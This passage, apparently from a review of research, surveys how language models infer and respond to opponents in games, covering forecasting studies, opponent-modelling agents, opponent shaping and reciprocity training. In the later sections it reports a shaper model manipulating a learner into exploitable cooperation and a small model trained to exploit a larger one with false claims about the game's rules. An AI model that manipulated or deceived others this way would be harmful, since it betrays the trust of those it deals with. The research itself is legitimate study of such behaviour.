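### Payoff, forecast and belief

Those matches come from *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), which tries to separate good play from opponent modelling. The main opponents are *k-ToM* ("theory of mind") agents, which Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau developed in 2014. A ToM0 agent estimates how often the other player picks each place. A ToM1 agent assumes that the other player is a ToM0 agent and estimates what that agent believes, given the moves so far. A ToM2 agent keeps a probability that the other player is ToM0 and a probability that it is ToM1. Level-k players also reason one step above their opponents, but k-ToM agents update their beliefs after every round. Describing an agent's state takes 2 numbers for ToM0, 13 for ToM1 and 37 for ToM2.

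Because these opponents are programs, the researchers can read two numbers before each round: q, the probability that the opponent will pick the first place, and b, the probability the opponent assigns to the language model picking that place. They can then score a language model on its payoff, its forecast of q and its report of b.

The scores can rank forecasts differently. If q is 0.9, a forecast of 0.55 leads to the right move, although its squared error is 0.12. If q is 0.55, a forecast of 0.45 leads to the wrong move, with a squared error of only 0.01.

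Without extra training, larger models did not play better. Against ToM2, Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points a match as seeker and 11.1 as hider in its 3-billion-parameter version, and 13.0 and 16.1 in its 72-billion-parameter version. Asking models to write down the opponent's likely strategy and next move before choosing had mixed effects. It gained OpenAI's GPT-5.4 9 points a match as hider against ToM2, but cost Qwen2.5-32B about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against the opponent that repeats wins and switches after losses. (The Qwen comparison used older runs whose prompts and settings also differed, so the extra writing may not explain the whole loss.)

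Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves. Against ToM2, it went from losing 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3 as seeker, and from losing 14.4 to losing 1.2 as hider. A second version, trained to write out its prediction as well as its move, also improved in both roles but forecast q poorly. On six recorded matches, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5.

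### Using information and inferring it

They next trained Qwen2.5-7B on the forecasts themselves, giving it the opponent's type and settings but not the opponent's current beliefs or the exact rule for updating them. The table shows the average squared error on recorded matches. Each pair of rows uses its own set of matches, so only rows within a pair are comparable.

| Model | Information besides the record of play | Forecast error |
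|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before forecast training | Opponent's type and settings | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after forecast training | Opponent's type and settings | 0.010 |
| Trained further, always with type and settings | None | 0.049 |
| Trained further, without them in half the examples | None | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own estimate of b | 0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 | The true b | 0.015 |

Always answering 0.5 would have given an error of 0.059 on the first pair's matches, so forecast training turned a useless forecaster into a good one. But its accuracy depended on the details supplied in the prompt. Removing them raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052 on a fresh set of matches. The third and fourth rows show two ways of continuing the training for the same number of steps. Leaving out the details half the time reduced the error by about a third overall, though it fell against ToM1 and ToM2 and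 rose against ToM0. Even then, against ToM2, the model's advantage over always answering 0.5 was too small to be statistically reliable.

GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. When it had the opponent's exact updating rules, it calculated q to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rules or the opponent's type, its forecast error was about 0.06, and its reports of b had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. A predictor trained for this task reached a forecast error of 0.019 from the same observations, so the record of play contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. However, the predictor had the advantage of practising on other matches against the same kinds of opponent.

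Giving GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief b raised the share of its moves that were best responses from 67 to 96 per cent. Shuffled beliefs from other matches did not help in the same way, so the content of the belief mattered. But b almost reveals the best response, because a seeker who expects the hider to pick the first place will probably pick it too. GPT-5.4 could have used this rule without any deeper model of its opponent.

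The evidence shows only that, in this game, both models used information about an opponent much better than they inferred it, and that better play did not prove better inference. The game has only two actions, some of the GPT-5.4 tests cover just six matches, and the forecasts come from recorded matches in which the model's own moves had no effect. Xie and colleagues have not yet tested whether the improved forecasts would raise payoffs in live play.

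GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests whether GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash randomise in the proportions that equilibrium requires in a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Because it tests randomising, and one of its tasks has no opponent, it does not show whether newer models are better at inferring what an opponent believes.

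### Beliefs inside the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so researchers can measure its predictions along the way. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das, Dube and a colleague, 2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of the 30-round repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies (always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger). After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers prompted it to name the opponent's strategy and its own next move, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

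The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of move, which settled only near the end of the reasoning. The belief stopped changing 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against constant defectors and 88 per cent of the way through against tit-for-tat. In most games, a correct belief was also associated with a better move.

The model did not always need a correct belief about its opponent to play well. It identified the random opponent only 26 per cent of the time, yet gave the best move a probability of 0.87. Constant defection is the best response to three of the five strategies, and the model leaned towards defection when unsure.

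The same leaning hurt the model's play against tit-for-tat. After a few rounds of mutual defection, the model increasingly identified its opponent as a constant defector and kept defecting. In 95 per cent of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, it had given the right one earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. Not all of these are errors of reasoning, because its input covered only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a constant defector. The model could have told tit-for-tat from the other two by cooperating once, the kind of probe that Carmel and Markovitch's exploring agent was designed to consider.

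### Adding an explicit model

If language models don't reliably infer their opponents, a programmer can build the inference into the agent. *Hypothetical Minds*, an agent that Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built mainly on GPT-4, writes down guesses about another player in plain language, such as "always plays rock". It then uses each guess to predict the player's next move and updates the guess's score V:

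V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent trusts a guess once V passes 0.7. A guess that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, and a single mistake then drops it to about 0.23. The agent also sees its best earlier guesses when it writes new ones, so it can refine them. Denzinger and Hamdan's hunters tested ready-made stereotypes in much the same way, but this agent writes its own during play.

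Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In a two-player game based on rock-paper-scissors, it beat every other method, including two reinforcement learning methods, in all nine scenarios. In one of these, the opponent always played the best response to the agent's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent often identified its partner's strategy correctly, but a reinforcement learning method called OPRE earned more overall, probably because OPRE moved around the map and collected resources more efficiently.

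Scoring the guesses accounted for part of the gain. GPT-4 sometimes found the right guess by reasoning alone, but the agent did better when it kept and tested several guesses. The results are averages over only five episodes per scenario. The researchers had to write the game's rules and the structure of the reasoning into the prompts by hand.

*Structured Opponent Modeling*, which Cao and colleagues present in *SOM*, keeps a diagram of how the opponent decides. The diagram links what the opponent can observe to its possible beliefs, and those to its action. In a game where everyone picks a number from 1 to 100 and the closest to 80 per cent of the average wins, one chain might run from last round's average, through a belief that the average will keep falling, to a lower guess. The agent builds and uses the diagram in four steps:

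1. After each opponent move, the language model writes an explanation of it.
2. A second call to the model turns the explanation into links in the diagram and merges beliefs that mean the same thing. The agent keeps only the beliefs that come up most often.
3. To predict the next move, the agent works through the diagram from observations to action. At each link, it looks up similar steps from earlier successful predictions.
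4. If the prediction turns out to be right, the agent stores the steps that led to it.

With GPT-4o as the base model, this agent won 53 per cent of number-guessing games on average across a range of opponents. An agent that used level-k reasoning won 45 per cent, and GPT-4o without any added method won 8 per cent. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, this agent survived 7.8 rounds, against 7.1 for the level-k agent. All the opponents were language models using one of these prompting methods, so the results are limited evidence of how it would play against people or trained agents.

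The table shows what happened in the number game as Cao and colleagues added one component at a time:

| Version of the agent | Prediction error (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0 | 0.04 |
| With direct links from observations to action | 30.4 | 0.19 |
| With beliefs in between | 27.1 | 0.51 |
| With rare beliefs removed | 26.9 | 0.54 |
| With stored examples | 25.3 | 0.61 |

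The first set of links cut the prediction error by nearly 13 points and raised the win rate by 0.15. Adding beliefs cut the error by 3 more points but raised the win rate by 0.32. The last two gains are within the uncertainty of the win rates.

The finished diagram and examples also helped weaker models. Llama-3-8B, which had won 7 per cent of its games against the same opponent, won 31 per cent with the opponent model that GPT-4o had built. One agent can thus use an explicit opponent model that another has built. Cao and colleagues caution that the diagram describes patterns in the opponent's behaviour and doesn't establish how the opponent decides. A wrong explanation can also produce a correct prediction, and the agent would then store that explanation as a good example.

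### Fictitious play by simulation

Negotiation is harder to model because offers and their accompanying messages can take endless forms and rarely repeat, so counting actions is useless. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces both steps of fictitious play with calls to a language model.

In one of Liu and colleagues' games, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargain over an item for up to ten turns, without knowing each other's limits, and then start again in a new episode. A second language model, rather than a table of counts, is used to model the opponent. It reads all the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. It is prompted to predict the reply that favours the agent when it is unsure, much as Chakraborty and Stone's learner was optimistic about histories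 it had not seen. The agent drafts five possible moves based on different strategies, plays out the rest of the negotiation after each one against the simulated opponent, and makes the move that ended best, rather than calculating a best response. When both negotiators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues used a smaller model for the simulation so that the agent would not predict its opponent by consulting a copy of it.

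In one study of negotiation between language models, none of seven personas, such as "cunning" or "fair", was best against all the others, so some form of adaptation was needed. But two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could read their past negotiations mostly did no better in the last five of 20 episodes than in the first five.

With Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, the simulating agent gained more over the plain model than any other method in 11 of 12 comparisons, across two games and two roles in each, but some of its leads were tiny. As a seller, Qwen3 gained 18.5 points with simulation and 18.1 when it only rated its five draft moves, so most of that gain came from considering several moves. As a buyer, it gained 10.0 with simulation and 4.1 without, which is better evidence for the opponent model. As the record grew, the opponent model's ranking of the five moves also came closer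 to the ranking that the real opponent would have produced.

Like ordinary fictitious play, this method describes the opponent's average behaviour and treats it as fixed. It imitates a version of fictitious play that adds random noise to the player's choices. That version guarantees that, over a long game, the player does about as well as the best single strategy chosen in hindsight, even against a changing opponent. The proof covers games with a short list of actions, not the language-model approximation. The guarantee also does not account for the player's influence on the opponent, because it assumes the opponent would have made the same moves against every strategy.

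### Language models that shape their opponents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can steer another's learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and each gave its move as a single letter. The opponent was a naive learner that updated its weights by reinforcement learning after each 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over them. SHAPER has the same design and carries information between episodes in its network's memory. Gemma has no such memory, so the researchers put a running count of past outcomes in its prompt, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".

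The table gives average rewards per round after training. In this prisoner's dilemma, players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In the *stag hunt*, two players who hunt a stag together earn 4 each. A player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, while a player who hunts hare always earns something.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
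|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting in almost every round while its opponent cooperated. This goes beyond the extortion of Press and Dyson, which leaves the opponent a reason to cooperate, whereas this opponent would have earned ten times as much by always defecting. The shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally cut it almost to nothing. By then the opponent rarely defected, so it probably had too little experience of defecting to learn that it earned more.

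The shaper's success depends on its opponent. Each shaper was tested against the same naive learner it had trained with, never against another shaper or an unfamiliar opponent. Shapers trained anew with learners that had different starting habits did equally well. In matching pennies, the learner also updated at a tenth of the usual rate, because at the usual rate two naive learners settled into predictable play. The last two rows show that shaping can help both players when their interests coincide or when the researchers reward the shaper for cooperation.

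### Training for reciprocity

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* is about how to train a model that cooperates and can't easily be exploited. Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, each playing copies of itself and maximising its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models were fairly cooperative before this training, but afterwards every family was greedy in all three games tested.

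In the most demanding game, *Trust-and-Split*, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to their requests. Players who always request all ten coins get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. They would average 50 if they told the truth about their hands and gave all the coins to the player who values them more.

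Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the method that reinforces moves that help an opponent when the game has been going well for the agent. The model played both current and earlier versions of itself. The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split, next to models trained only for their own reward ("greedy") or for the sum of both players' rewards ("generous"):

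| Agent | Other player | Agent earns | Other player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous | Generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment model mostly cooperated with copies of itself, lost little to greedy players and took some advantage of generous ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors after losing the first round. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat also worked in this game, but not in the two bargaining games.

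A harder test is to train an opponent specifically to beat the agent. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting and trained a small Qwen model against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. When they trained a new model against the frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because the agent punished greed. The frozen agent no longer calculates anything about its opponent's learning, but its reciprocal policy still influences that learning, as tit-for-tat does.

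Training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. Advantage Alignment also requires the other player's rewards during training, which are easy to obtain when a model plays copies of itself but would be hard to get from strangers.
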